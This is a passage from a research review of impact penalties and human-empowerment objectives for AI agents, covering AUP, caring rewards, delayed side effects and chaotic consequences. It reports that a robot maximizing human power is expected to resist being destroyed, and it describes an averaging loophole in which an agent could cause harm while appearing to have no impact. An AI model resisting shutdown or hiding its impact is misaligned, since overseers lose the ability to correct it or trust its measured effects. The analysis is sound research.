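AUP and the future-task method both protect the agent's own options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out. A slow effect can therefore harm people without costing the agent anything. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, reward the agent for how well others can expect to do after it finishes. When its task ends in state s′, the agent receives an extra reward of

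γα Σ P(V) V(s′)

Each V is a possible value function of somebody who acts later, and P(V) is its probability. The caring coefficient α sets how much these people count.

This reward can account for slow effects that AUP does not penalize. Suppose the agent has no use for a neighbour's house and leaves a fuse burning in it. None of the agent's own goals becomes harder to achieve, so AUP gives it no penalty. But the neighbour's expected reward falls as soon as the fuse is lit.

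V also reflects how the neighbour will actually behave, whereas AUP's Q-values are based on the best possible behaviour. If the neighbour could put out the fuse but doesn't know about it, V still includes the loss. The discount factor in V limits how late an effect can be and still count, and a learned V must have been trained on similar cases.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also suggest rewarding the agent for finishing in a state where other people can still start their options. In reinforcement learning, an option is a ready-made skill with a set of states in which someone can start it. This check would miss many slow effects. For example, a neighbour who can start cooking when the agent finishes appears unharmed, even if the kitchen will burn down before the meal is ready. Also counting the expected reward from each option would cover such cases.

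In one of their experiments, two agents need the same key to build a box. If the first agent ignores the second, it leaves with the key and scores −24, while the second scores −123. Returning the key takes one extra step and changes the scores to −25 and −33, so a caring coefficient just above 0.011 is enough to make this worthwhile. With a coefficient above 1, the first agent lets the other use the key first, and the scores become −33 and −25. Taking the key has lasting consequences, but the other agent loses access to it immediately, so the experiment doesn't test slow effects.

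The first agent in this experiment received a share of the other's rewards as they arrived. If it keeps receiving that share until everyone has finished, late harm counts when it happens, and nobody needs a value function to predict it. But this requires knowing the others' reward functions, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave open how to obtain realistic value or reward functions. They also note that the agent may never finish its task if finishing triggers a large penalty for harm to others.

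Caring more about others can also make the agent intervene more. In another example, an agent with a high coefficient for one person gives up 50 to build a fence around that person's garden, which forces someone else to take a longer route.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) treat delay explicitly in a measure of human power. For each goal a person might have, they calculate the discounted probability that the person achieves it, given a model of how people behave. They then combine these probabilities across goals, people and future times on a logarithmic scale. They require that delaying every goal equally not change how situations rank. The logarithm ensures this by turning a common factor of γᵈ into the same added constant for every choice, whereas in AUP that factor shrinks the differences between choices.

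This does not fully protect against a single late loss. Suppose one person's power stays constant for 100 steps and then falls permanently by one bit, which roughly halves the number of goals the person can achieve. An immediate loss of this size would lower the long-term measure by one bit. If the parameters for aversion to uncertainty, to inequality between people, and to inequality over time are all 1, the late loss lowers it by log₂(1 + γ¹⁰⁰), which is about 0.07 bits when γ is 0.97 and 0.45 bits when γ is 0.99.

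The 2026 paper is theoretical and leaves estimation in large worlds to future work. An earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), includes one gridworld experiment with γ = 0.99. In all five runs, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside for a person. It had no opportunity to cause slow damage. Heitzig and Potham expect that such a robot would usually resist being destroyed, because people would permanently lose its help.

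Nobody seems to have used learned auxiliary values to test a 2025 or 2026 measure of impact or human power on delayed side effects. Tong and colleagues learned their auxiliary values, but their agent's side effect, smashing a vat, is immediate. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, model a delayed negative effect of asking people to complete health surveys, but their agent learns about that effect as part of its task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* accounts for bad outcomes discovered late when adjusting the weight of its penalty, but this adjustment doesn't help the penalty predict them.

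Data on slow harm to people are also scarce. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) warns that AI assistants designed to satisfy users in the short term may reduce those users' power over their own lives in the long term. It leaves effects that build up over several conversations to future research.

### Effects that nobody can trace

Looking further ahead eventually stops helping, because almost every action has enormous consequences that nobody can foresee. Naiff and Goel give the example of lifting a finger, which could alter the weather, delay a conception by seconds and cause a different person to be born. They also describe an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth and shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If impact were measured by the amount of mass moved, this shift would count as far larger than killing everyone.

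Discounting limits how much such effects count. The weighted difference between two futures shrinks over time if the difference doubles more slowly than its weight halves. If it doubles faster, the weighted difference grows until the futures are as different as any two possible futures. The weight halves about every 23 steps at a γ of 0.97 but only every 173 at 0.996, so raising γ to count slow damage also gives more weight to chaotic change.

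How much this affects the penalty depends on what the program compares. If it compares one predicted future with another, chaos can make even a harmless action look important. Lindner and colleagues consider describing the world in less detail but doubt that this would solve the problem, because changes in the weather would still be visible.

Comparing averages works better. If the agent can't tell how lifting a finger will affect the weather, its expected auxiliary value is the same whether or not it lifts the finger. Exact Q-values are averages of this kind, so AUP with exact values would already ignore effects that the agent can't predict. Lindner and colleagues suggested comparing the probability of each state after the agent's actions with its probability under the baseline, but knew of no method that did this.

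Estimating averages from rollouts takes a lot of computation. Suppose an action changes the average auxiliary value by a tenth of the standard deviation across possible futures. A program needs about 800 rollouts with the action and 800 without it to bring the standard error down to half the size of that change.

Averages can also conceal harm. If a visitor sometimes knocks over a vase, an agent could prevent those accidents, break the vase itself just as often, and appear to have no impact. Using the same random events in both futures would expose this, but in a chaotic world the futures would soon diverge anyway.

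Better prediction doesn't remove the difficulty. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent with a very accurate physics engine could foresee many more harmless consequences, so more of its ordinary actions would look impactful. Making its predictions less accurate would be a poor solution, because the agent needs accurate ones to avoid damage. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the penalty has to distinguish a hurricane from an ordinary change in the weather, which requires information about what people value.
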